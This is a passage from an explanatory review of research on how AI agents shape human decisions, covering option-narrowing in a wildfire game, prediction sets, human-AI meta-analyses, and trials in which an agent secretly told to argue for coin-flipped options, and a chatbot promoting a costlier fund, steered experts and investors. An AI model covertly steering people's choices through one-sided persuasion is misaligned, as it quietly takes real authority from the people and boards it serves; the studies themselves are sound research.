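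He proposes two remedies. An *Agent Charter* is a set of standing instructions that the person writes in advance, when not under time pressure. For example, if the charter tells the agent to flag any supplier renewal that costs over 5 per cent more than before, and the officer orders such a renewal at eleven at night, the agent records the conflict and shows it to the officer before proceeding. *Reflective Escrow* is an approval gate. The agent completes a consequential task but withholds the result until the person submits a revised instruction, which must change an assumption, a constraint, a trade-off or the criterion of success rather than just the wording.

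Schrage would also measure how people respond to an agent's proposals. Suppose the agent suggests accepting a 6 per cent price rise, the officer commits to no more than 4, and the company ends up paying 6. Schrage calls the 2-point gap between the suggestion and the officer's commitment revision distance, and the 2-point gap between the commitment and the outcome commitment drift. Net drift, the difference between the suggestion and the outcome, is zero, so anyone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the officer had done nothing. A fourth measure, the deference rate, is the share of recommendations that the person leaves unchanged. It is about 94 per cent for an officer who revises one in seventeen. Schrage concedes that it is impossible to tell well-placed trust from inattention by the deference rate alone.

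The paper contains no data. Schrage says he borrows the vocabulary of game theory without the mathematics, and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which published the paper, calls his approach theoretical. It also mentions a finding by another of its researchers, Renee Gosline, that well-placed friction improves outcomes with little loss of efficiency. BIT's experiment is less encouraging, because although its reflective model made people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent, it did not significantly reduce the effect of sunk costs, and more than a third of the participants in that group gave up before the end. People might be more patient with an escrow that holds up real work, or they might learn to change one constraint at random so that the agent releases the file.

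Schrage's new position is in tension with the 2025 claim. He now holds that agents built for convenience can weaken strategic judgment even while they raise productivity. He predicts that over the next decade one group of people will use agents to avoid deliberating and will report real gains in satisfaction and productivity. If he is right, one would expect contented executives and 200,000 saved hours whether the software was strengthening or weakening people's judgment, so the 2024 and 2025 interviews could not have been used to determine which was happening.

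His measures would do better, but they only cover what happens from the agent's first suggestion onward. An officer could revise half of the agent's suggestions, keep every commitment and score well on all four measures while the agent kept discarding the options the officer would have liked best.

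## The wildfire game: an AI that narrows the options and leaves the choice to a person

Discarding options can also help the person who has to choose. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people fought simulated forest fires while an AI agent decided which moves they could make, and they could not override it. The players did much better than people who could make any move, and slightly better than the agent alone.

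### From scores to a menu

The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. On every turn the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt, and the other fires can spread. A healthy tile shows between one and nine trees. Each burning neighbour has a 30 per cent chance of igniting a three-tree tile and a 90 per cent chance of igniting a nine-tree tile. A fire left alone dies after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left. Players have to think ahead, because they can often leave a fire in thin woodland for later, but one at the edge of a dense block may later spread to many tiles.

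The agent had learned the game over 150,000 practice rounds by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. On each turn it scores every burning tile by estimating how well the rest of the game will go if the player puts that tile out now. Its training and the players' own score both penalise lost tiles, so the conflict of interest in Aghion and Tirole's model hardly arises.

The system turns the scores into a menu in three steps:

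1. It rescales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1.
2. It adds a small random boost to every score except the highest.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring tile and every other tile whose boosted score is within ε of the highest.

The number ε (epsilon), also between 0 and 1, controls how many burning tiles the player can choose from. At 1 she can choose any of them, and at 0 she can normally choose only the one the agent rates highest. The other tiles appear faded on her screen, and she cannot select them. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is the level where the computer narrows the options to a few.

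Here is one turn with five burning tiles. The scores are invented, and the random boost happens to be 0.01.

| Burning tile | Agent's score | Score with boost | Tight menu, ε = 0.1 (cut-off 0.82) | Loose menu, ε = 0.5 (cut-off 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.92 (no boost) | Available | Available |
| B | 0.87 | 0.88 | Available | Available |
| C | 0.77 | 0.78 | Faded | Available |
| D | 0.52 | 0.53 | Faded | Available |
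| E | 0.10 | 0.11 | Faded | Faded |

The tight menu lets the player choose between A and B, which the agent rates almost equally. The loose menu also lets her pick D, which the agent rates far lower. This gives her more freedom to correct the agent but also makes it easier to blunder.

### Finding the best size

The best ε depends on how people choose, so the researchers had to learn it from play. They treated the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one without wasting too many coins. Here, each value of ε is a machine, one complete game is a pull of the lever, and the game's reward is the payout.

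There are infinitely many values of ε between 0 and 1, so the search can work only if the result of a game at one value is also evidence about nearby values. The random boost ensures this. Without it, a tile that scores 0.05 below the best would be missing from every menu until ε reached 0.05 and would then appear on all of them. With the boost used in the experiment, the tile appears about 5 per cent of the time at ε = 0.03, 32 per cent at 0.04, 62 per cent at 0.045, and always from 0.05. Straitouri and colleagues prove that, as a result, the average rewards at two values of ε differ by at most a constant times the distance between those values. This property, called Lipschitz continuity, means that a small change in ε cannot make the average reward jump.

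Their algorithm uses this property to zoom in:

1. It splits the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and collects a few games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. It discards any interval whose midpoint did so much worse than the best midpoint that the best ε is unlikely to lie inside.
3. It halves the intervals that remain and collects more games at each new midpoint. With the settings in the paper, it collects 4 games per midpoint in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third.
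4. It stops when it has used up its allowance of games, and returns the midpoint with the best average.

The researchers tested the algorithm on games that people had already played. For the same number of games, it came closer to the best setting than a method that divided the games evenly among 100 values. The run they illustrate used 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as the participants had played, so the algorithm must have reused some of the recorded results. A company that makes thousands of similar decisions a week could run such a search, but a manager who renews four carrier contracts a year makes too few decisions for it.

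### What the players achieved

Each participant played ten games with menus of various sizes, for 16,000 games in all. The researchers paid £9 an hour and doubled the pay of the top tenth. Menus worked best at an ε of roughly 0.08 to 0.12. At the best setting, players' rewards were 29.65 per cent better than those of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31 per cent better than those of the agent playing alone.

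The reward counts tiles lost to fire, so these percentages describe losses. If unsupported players lost a hypothetical 40 tiles in an average game, supported players would lose about 28 and the agent alone about 29. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent, and the players' choices saved about one more tile in this example.

The method guarantees part of this result. A menu with ε at 0 is almost the same as the agent playing alone, and one with ε at 1 is the same as the person playing alone, so the best setting cannot on average be worse than either. But the best setting could have been 0, which would have meant that the players contributed nothing. The researchers picked the best range after seeing the results for all of them, which tends to overstate the advantage of the best one, although supported players also beat the agent at several settings. The extra tile is also unlikely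 to come from chance picks among good moves, because a coin toss between A and B would beat the agent's favourite only if the agent ranked close alternatives less accurately than chance.

Straitouri and colleagues leave open what determines how much people add. A likely explanation is that the agent's errors matter most when its scores are close, which is when the menu offers more than one tile. Suppose that 100 turns are close calls and another 100 are clear. On the close calls, the agent finds the best move 55 times and the player 60 times. On the clear ones, the agent finds it 95 times and the player 70. The agent alone then gets 150 turns right and the player alone 130. If the player decides the close calls and has to accept the agent's move on the clear ones, together they get 60 + 95 = 155. If the agent instead gave a single recommendation that the player could ignore, she would have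 to work out for herself which calls were close to reach 155.

### Prediction sets

The same group first tried this idea on questions with one right answer. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* that a person who receives a single recommendation must judge when to trust it, and that nobody had found a dependable way to help people do so. They therefore replaced the recommendation with a prediction set, a list of possible answers from which the person has to pick.

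A statistical method called conformal prediction controls how often the right answer is on the list. Suppose a classifier, a program that gives each possible label a probability, labels 99 photographs with known contents, and in 90 of them it gives the correct label a probability of at least 20 per cent. If the system then lists every label with a probability of 20 per cent or more, the list will include the correct label for about 90 per cent of new photographs of the same sort. When the classifier rates a blurred animal as 55 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog and 10 per cent bear, the system lists cat and dog, while for an obvious cat it lists only cat.

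A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to omit the right answer. To use invented figures again, if 95 per cent of short lists contain the answer and people then find it 90 per cent of the time, they get 85.5 per cent right. If 99 per cent of longer lists contain it but people then find it only 80 per cent of the time, they get about 79 per cent right. The 2022 paper tested the method only in simulations.

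Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested an AI that narrows the options with 2,751 people, who sorted photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right 76 per cent of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8 per cent. Participants who had to choose from the classifier's list were more accurate, at every competitive setting, than those who could also click "Other" and give any label they liked.

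This fits poorly with Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which the right to add an option protects the approver. But the proposer in that model has different aims from the approver, whereas the classifier had no aims and every photograph had a correct label. People lost accuracy by choosing labels outside the list when they should have chosen from it. If whoever writes the list has different aims, or if nobody can check the answer, the freedom to choose something else may be worth the extra errors. Even for their own system, Straitouri and colleagues noted in 2022 that experts should perhaps be able to switch it off in extreme circumstances.

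Two later papers extended the method. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) proves that finding the best possible list is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. It also offers a shortcut whose lists came close to the best possible in simulations. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) adapts the lists to teams with several human experts.

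The wildfire game was a harder test because each move changes the turns that follow. With photographs, the group could assume that someone who found the right label on a long list would also have found it on a shorter list that contained it, so one answer gave information about many list sizes. The group could not make that assumption in a game of thirty moves, so it used the random boost instead.

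### Why most combinations do worse

People and AI working together outperform the better of the two less often than the wildfire result might suggest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.39. If only performance had mattered, it would have been better on average to use whichever of the two was stronger by itself.

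In the wildfire game, people choose from a set of options and the AI is stronger than the person. Both features went with losses. Tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks in which they created something showed a gain of 0.19, though that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. When the AI was stronger than the person, the two together did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, and when the person was stronger, they did 0.46 better than the person alone.

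Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one team's experiments, which used the same design for several tasks. The AI alone was 73 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, and the two together were 69 per cent accurate. The AI was also 73 per cent accurate at identifying birds, but people were 81 per cent accurate and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task, unlike those who are bad at it, also know when to overrule the AI.

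If they are right, the wildfire players avoided the usual loss because they never had to make that judgment. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The wildfire agent instead makes the clear decisions itself and leaves the close ones to the player. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed a small average gain, but three experiments are too few to confirm it.

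The problem persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents that find papers, extract the results and update the averages as new work appears. By 26 October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, a slightly larger shortfall than in the earlier analysis.

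Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is consistent with the wildfire experiment. The 2026 analysis also found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained itself, whereas the 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, since studies that divide the work or provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

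### Being right without feeling in charge

All these studies measure performance. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, also asked people what it was like to have their options removed. Their 274 participants each watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as a failing battery or a line of trees, and had seven seconds to choose how to save it. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, participants could select all six, four, two or only one, and the AI had greyed out the rest. The researchers kept the correct action available in every video except the last, where every action led to a crash.

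People with one available action made the fastest and most accurate decisions, but they felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions. They could only accept the action or let the drone crash, which put them in much the same position as someone at an approval gate who receives a single proposal.

The gap in autonomy widened with practice. After the first video, people with six actions rated their autonomy about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than people with one action. After the ninth, they rated it about 0.9 points higher. The gap between people with two actions and people with one grew from 0.3 to 1.0 by the fifth video, then fell to about 0.6. Averaged over the whole session, people with two actions felt about as much autonomy as people with six.

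Faas and colleagues see an opportunity in this, because a system could remove most of the bad options without making the work feel pointless. They also see a danger, because a designer could add a second option that makes no practical difference and leave people feeling in control. Feeling autonomous is therefore poor evidence of real authority. If a company surveyed its managers about their AI tools, even those who decide very little might report feeling in control.

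Among participants with at least two actions to choose from, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in decision accuracy. Feeling autonomous may have improved performance, but success may also have made participants feel more in charge, since they learned after each video whether they had saved the drone.

The players in the wildfire game probably had a mixture of these experiences, with one tile available on clear turns and several on close ones. Straitouri and colleagues report how well they played but not how they felt. Ten games are unlikely to wear anyone down, but a dispatcher who did this for years might stop looking at the map.

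### Options that disappear because nobody wants them any more

The wildfire menu resets every turn, so a tile that the system fades now may be available on the next. Over a longer period, an AI that recommends what a person already values can narrow her choices without removing any of the options. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) shows how this can happen by simulating a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good in the long run.

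First they let the person's valuation of each action drift at random. After 10,000 steps, she still used all four actions about equally often. Then they added an AI that recommended whichever action it estimated she valued most, and assumed that each recommendation slightly raised her valuation of that action. Although this effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, one action had crowded out the other three by the end.

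A nudge this small can matter because random influences largely cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. If a typical random push has size 1, 10,000 of them leave a valuation roughly 100 away from where it began, in either direction. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in one direction move it by 50. An action that gains an early lead by luck gets recommended, which extends its lead, and the other actions rarely get another chance. When the AI knew only the person's original values and could not update them, the narrowing was weaker but did not stop.

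The AI in this simulation is truthful, knows what the person values and has no goal except to serve her. Mitelut and colleagues call its effect a loss of agency and regard such outcomes as catastrophic. The simulation doesn't support a claim that strong, because it assumes the influence that causes the harm and leaves out boredom, friends and rival advisers. The four actions were also equally rewarding at first, so a person who settled on one of them had not obviously lost anything. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles the beverage company's feedback loop, except that the company could find the dropped price cut in its records. If the sales leader has simply stopped liking price cuts, the menu can be complete and the choice will look free in the records.

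### An AI that misreads the menu

A manager who checks whether an AI's recommendations match her own choices may still not learn whether it shares her priorities. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) shows mathematically why. In its model, a person gives the AI a list of options. The AI may misread the list, leaving out some options or adding others. It then recommends the option it ranks highest among those it has considered. The person sees the recommendation but not the ranking or the misreading.

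Their basic assumption, monotonicity, is that adding options to the list never makes the AI stop considering one it already considered. This is enough to reveal some disagreements. Suppose the manager prefers renegotiating with the carrier to closing the depot, and likes making fewer deliveries least. She asks the AI to choose between the first two, and it recommends renegotiating, as she would. She then adds fewer deliveries to the list, and it recommends closing the depot. The AI considered renegotiating the first time, so it must have considered it the second time too and ranked closing the depot higher. It therefore agreed with her at first only because it had overlooked closing the depot.

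If the AI had recommended the carrier both times, she could not tell whether it ranked the carrier first or had never treated the depot as an option. She could settle this by offering the depot alone. If the AI recommended the depot then, it must also have treated it as an option on the longer lists, and so must rank the carrier higher.

In general, the AI's ranking can differ from a person's even when every recommendation matches her preferences. To recover the whole ranking, Kops and Tsakas need a stronger assumption, double monotonicity, which adds that the AI treats one list as part of another only when it is. The only error this still allows is a consistent mix-up of labels, such as always reading "depot" as "carrier" and "carrier" as "depot". A further condition, idempotence, rules out this mix-up by requiring that interpreting a list a second time changes nothing. The AI's recommendations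 then pass the standard economic test of consistency, which means that if it ever recommends the carrier when the depot is available, it never recommends the depot when the carrier is available.

In the case most like a hidden filter, which is also the most discouraging, the AI always recommends something from the real list but may ignore any of the other options without following a pattern. An observer then can't infer anything about its ranking from its recommendations. An AI that recommends the carrier might rank it first, or might rank it last and have ignored every other option.

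The model assumes that an AI always gives the same answer to the same list, but language models often don't. Testing every list is also impractical, since ten options make 1,023 possible lists. In the model, the person writes the list herself. Because an intelligent choice architecture writes it for her, she would first have to collect its options and then offer them back in different combinations.

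### A game that keeps score

The wildfire players did not need any of these tests, because each game ended with a score, the number of healthy tiles. Straitouri and colleagues used that score to train the agent, to compare values of ε with their algorithm, and to show that the players had added something. They call the game a toy and suggest trying real tasks and varying ε from one situation to the next. Their algorithm would still need a score for each attempt.

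The score also determines which menus count as good, and it treats all tiles alike. If a player cares most about a few tiles around a village, but protecting them means losing more forest elsewhere, the system may fade the move she wants, and the result would count as an improvement in the experiment. She can accept that every tile is worth one point because it is a rule of the game. The manager with three plans for cutting delivery costs has no such rule, and part of what she must decide is how much a strike, a closed depot or a late delivery should count.

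## The analysts' trial: experts choosing between options an AI agent argues for

Statisticians have to choose what to measure before they can calculate anything. To find out whether a training course raised wages, an analyst must first decide whether "wages" means hourly pay or yearly earnings, and either is reasonable. As AI agents take over the coding and arithmetic, judgement calls like this make up more of the expert's remaining work. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), companies usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

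Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, tested this assumption on its own product. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent and secretly flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour at each step. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time. Unlike the wildfire players, they could have chosen the other option at any time.

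### A farming cooperative and its four choices

The analysts specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with separating causes from coincidences. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on request. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for members who want it. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend that the board extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent to justify the service, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

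Four decisions stood between the data and the estimate. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the two options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Why it can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield for each unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare | Advice may raise yields and costs together |
| How to compare farms | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences | Farms that joined may have been better from the start |
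| Which farms to assess | The full membership | The enrolled farms | Volunteers may gain more than other farms would |
| How to average the farms | By production | Each farm equally | Small farms may gain more than large ones |

Any of these decisions can move the estimate above or below the board's threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the service raises crop yield per hectare by 6 per cent and operating costs by 5 per cent. The gain is well above the threshold when measured per hectare, but only about 1 per cent when measured per pound spent, because 1.06 ÷ 1.05 is roughly 1.01.

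The comparison method can matter just as much. Levels adjustment compares the two groups of farms after the service has run, correcting for recorded differences such as size. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. If enrolled farms went from 100 units to 110 while similar farms outside the service went from 96 to 104, levels adjustment gives a gain of 110 − 104 = 6 units, and difference-in-differences gives 10 − 8 = 2. An analyst who suspects that the enrolled farms always had better soil will prefer difference-in-differences, but one who doubts that the two groups would have improved at the same pace without the service has a reason to avoid it.

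How to average the gains depends on whether the cooperative's board cares more about its typical member or about the total harvest. Suppose nine small farms each produce 10 tonnes and gain 5 per cent, and one large farm produces 110 tonnes and gains 1 per cent. The average farm gains 4.6 per cent, but the total harvest grows by 2.8 per cent.

For each analyst, separate coin flips decided which option the agent would argue for in each of the four decisions and in the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for those options, but also to be honest, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that their agent favored particular options.

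### What the coin flips settled

Herdağdelen and colleagues also express the 86 per cent as an effect of 72 percentage points. Call the options A and B. When the agent leaned towards A, about 86 per cent of choices went to A. When it leaned towards B, about 86 per cent went to B, which left 14 per cent for A. Reversing the lean therefore moved A's share from 14 per cent to 86, and 86 − 14 = 72. (These are averages over the four decisions.)

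The 72 is the better measure of influence, because some analysts who followed the agent would have chosen the same option anyway. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 14 of every 100 choices would have gone to A and another 14 to B whichever way the agent leaned, and the coin determined the other 72.

This is much larger than the average 1.4-point rise in take-up from the nudge trials that two organisations ran for governments. But the comparison overstates how persuasive the agent is, because a nudge has to get people to do something they were not going to do, whereas an analyst choosing between two respectable methods for a fictional client has little reason to resist.

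The agent's lean had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual limit of 5 in 100. Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about zero to 35 points for the true effect, so the result doesn't show that analysts made the recommendation independently.

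By then, the analysts' earlier choices had largely determined what they would recommend. The four coin flips that set the agent's leans on those choices were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations correctly, compared with about 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The four choices produce an estimate, and the recommendation depends on whether that estimate is above or below the board's threshold. An agent that has argued for yield per hectare may therefore not need to argue for a roll-out as well. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and with 16 possible combinations of leans spread over 50 people, luck may account for some of the fit.

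They also looked for recommendations that contradicted the analyst's own estimate, such as advice to close the service after estimating a gain of 6 per cent. The agent's lean seemed to make these 23 percentage points more common, but the result was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.110).

### Persuaded, or just going along

An analyst might follow the agent because its argument convinced her, because it spoke first, or because she had no preference and wanted to move on. The trial provides some evidence on each of these reasons.

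In 77 per cent of the decisions the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and Herdağdelen and colleagues suspect that many analysts had no opinion at that point. In 39 per cent, according to KIberblick, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option. Its influence came from "making the case for only one option", so it did not need to deceive anyone.

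KIberblick likens this to anchoring, the tendency of the first figure or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, a language model nearly eliminated the effect of a random number on people's guesses, whereas here the agent supplied the anchor. An anchor can work without any supporting reason, but the agent also gave reasons, and the analysts seem to have retained them. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word.

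Indifference cannot explain everything either. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60 per cent switched when the agent disagreed with them. That rate was 53 points higher than among analysts whose agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7 per cent of the latter switched. This is a problem because the coin had decided which good argument each analyst would hear, even though changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is normally a virtue. Someone who gave up levels adjustment after a well-made case for difference-in-differences might have heard an equally well-made case for keeping it if the coin had landed the other way.

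Few of the analysts' accounts would have revealed any of this. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in their justifications. Nobody guessed that its position had come from outside, and analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI misses much of its influence.

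The 15 per cent is weaker evidence of self-deception than it appears. If a client asks why an analyst used difference-in-differences, the proper answer is about soil and trends, whoever thought of it first. An analyst can give that answer honestly even after learning it from an agent ten minutes earlier. But the answer doesn't help a reader judge how independent the analysis was.

Neither experience, education, self-rated skill nor distrust of AI reliably protected participants, according to 凤凰网, though with 50 people the trial could have detected only large differences between such groups. Older research on experts found something similar. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with manipulated prices to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The asking price swayed them as much as it swayed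 undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

### How far the 86 per cent applies elsewhere

The figure comes from an agent instructed to argue for one option. An ordinary agent might mention both options or state a preference only in passing, and analysts might then follow it less. The trial is best read as a measure of how much an agent can influence analysts' choices through honest, one-sided argument.

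However, ordinary agents do have preferences. In a separate check, Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a preference, and KIberblick reports that it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Random choice would produce any particular set of five about 3 per cent of the time. The check can't establish how hard an uninstructed agent would press its preferences on a person.

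The analysts knew the statistics but were new to farming. An agronomist with years of experience comparing yields would probably have had firm views on what to measure, and might have asked the agent at the outset to follow them. Just under a third of the participants had worked as analysts for two years or less. All participants did a single task with synthetic data, and no real farm could lose its adviser as a result of their choices.

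Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis looks best after seeing the results. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick. This weakens the main result only a little. The 50 participants made four choices each, and about 172 of those 200 choices followed the lean. Even if the first 17 people had followed it every time, the other 33 would still have followed it in about 104 of their 132 choices, or 79 per cent. The late registration matters more for the borderline findings on the recommendation, where a different analysis might have moved the p-value across 0.05.

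### The case for using the agent anyway

The agent may have prevented problems far worse than its bias. 凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. If those figures are roughly right, the board of Greenfields should prefer an analyst with a biased agent to one with no agent, since a biased choice between two sound methods does less harm than a faulty calculation.

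This comparison was not randomised, however. The coin flips decided only which way an agent leaned, and all 50 analysts in the trial used one. The analyses without an agent came from outside the randomised comparison, and the people who produced them may have differed in skill, patience or interest. A difference of 49 points would be hard to explain entirely that way, but a fair test would have to assign the agent at random.

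Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, found a less favourable pattern among people who all had an agent. Twenty professionals with varying data science skills thought aloud as they used the same agent on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined what the agent returned, but they finished less of the test.

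The two findings are compatible because an agent can reduce errors on average even if the people who check it least still make more errors than those who check it most. But close checking would not have removed the leans at Greenfields, because there was no error to find.

### When following the agent is not a mistake

Most research on overreliance assumes that each question has a right answer. People rely on a machine too much when they accept its wrong answers, and too little when they reject its right ones. Herdağdelen and colleagues deliberately chose decisions where this test does not apply. Levels adjustment and difference-in-differences were both defensible, so an analyst who took whichever one the agent argued for made no error and had more time for the code. She could reasonably have chosen at random. Professionals often follow a colleague's habit or their employer's template for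 much the same reason.

The argument works for one choice by one analyst who has no stake in the outcome. It weakens when several choices shift the result in the same direction. Suppose the firm that supplies the advisory service also supplies the agent, and sets all four leans towards the options that produce a higher estimate. If analysts follow each lean 86 per cent of the time, and each choice is independent of the others, about 55 per cent of them will follow all four and about 90 per cent will follow at least three. Each choice would pass an audit. KIberblick observes that a review that checks only for errors will miss this kind of influence, because nothing in the decision is wrong.

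The same goes for many checks that scientists say they want. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, the research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists, and several said they compare an AI's answers with the original publications instead of trusting its summaries. This catches a false claim about a paper, but not a true argument for weighting farms by production. Ai2 also suggests that researchers may need to know which sources an agent left out and which method it followed. With a record of the method, a reviewer would at least know where to ask about the alternative.

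Some of the choices also belong to the board rather than the analyst. Whether a small farm's gain should count as much as a large one's depends on what the cooperative is for, and its members might well disagree about that. If the analyst lets the agent settle the question, the board still formally decides whether to keep the service but never learns that it had this question to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority has passed to the agent, or to whoever chose which way it leans, while the analyst and the board both think they are exercising their own.

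### Ten teams, one model

A default that does no harm in a single analysis can mislead people who read many analyses. Suppose ten teams analyse the Greenfields data, and analysts as a profession are evenly split between the two comparison methods. If the teams choose independently, at least nine of them will agree on a method only about 2 per cent of the time. A reader who saw such agreement would reasonably infer that something in the data favoured that method.

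If every team instead uses the same agent, which leans towards one method, and each team follows it with a probability of 86 per cent, the chance that at least nine of the ten teams choose that method rises to about 58 per cent. The reader sees the same near-unanimity, but most of it comes from the one agent that all ten teams used.

The board also can no longer tell from the estimates that the answer depends on the method. An even split between teams reporting a gain of 6 per cent and teams reporting 2 per cent would have shown this, but nine reports of 6 per cent and one of 2 per cent look like a firm result and an outlier. Averaging does not help, because it cancels out mistakes that the teams make independently but not those they share.

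Professions adopt shared conventions so that one study can be compared with the next. These conventions are public, somebody has defended them, and people can object to them. A model's default may have none of these properties, and it could change with the next version without announcement. If the agent's usual choices at Greenfields appeared in a statistics handbook as the recommended method, readers would at least know why nine teams had agreed.

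Herdağdelen and colleagues extend the worry to science and public policy, including AI safety research. Researchers who use a model to help judge whether models are safe must decide which behaviours to measure and how much evidence is enough. If several supposedly independent teams get those decisions from the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When one option is plainly worse

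An investment experiment suggests that people readily follow an agent even when the choice has consequences, which would weaken the defence of deference. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index fund providers, one of which was certain to leave them with less money.

Each participant first decided how much to invest per period, then picked one of two providers, whose funds tracked the same index. One charged a low commission on each purchase and a high management fee at the end, and the other did the reverse. If x is the payment per period, β the commission and α the management fee, the investor ends up with (x − β)(1 − α) multiplied by the growth of the index. Because that growth is the same for both funds, which provider is better doesn't depend on whether the market rises or falls.

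In an invented example, provider A charges a commission of 1 and a fee of 4 per cent, while provider B charges a commission of 4 and a fee of 1 per cent. An investor who puts in 50 each period has 49 × 0.96 = 47.04 left to grow with A and 46 × 0.99 = 45.54 with B. An investor who puts in 200 has 191.04 with A and 194.04 with B. The two providers are equal at exactly 100. At any other amount one of them is better, but few people would see which at a glance.

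Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which was randomly assigned to promote one of the providers. Compared with people who had no advice, the share choosing well was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. The 53-point difference between good and bad advice mattered financially because following bad advice cost the investor money.

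People evidently had trouble telling good advice from bad. But the figures do not show that bad advice has a stronger effect than good, because how much each can change the results depends on how many people choose well without advice.

Human advisers who earned a commission for steering investors also succeeded, but less often. A chatbot presented as the bank's own raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. These advisers were laypeople, and the gap was smaller but still present when the advisers were participants who said they worked as financial advisers.

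Greubel and colleagues searched the conversations for an explanation of the gap. The human and chatbot conversations had a similar number of messages, relied on similar arguments about fees and included clear recommendations about equally often, although the chatbot wrote at greater length. A language model rated how persuasive each conversation was, and its ratings accounted for a considerable part of the gap. That model was GPT-5 mini, the same as the chatbot, so the ratings may have been biased toward its own style, and Greubel and colleagues present the explanation as tentative.

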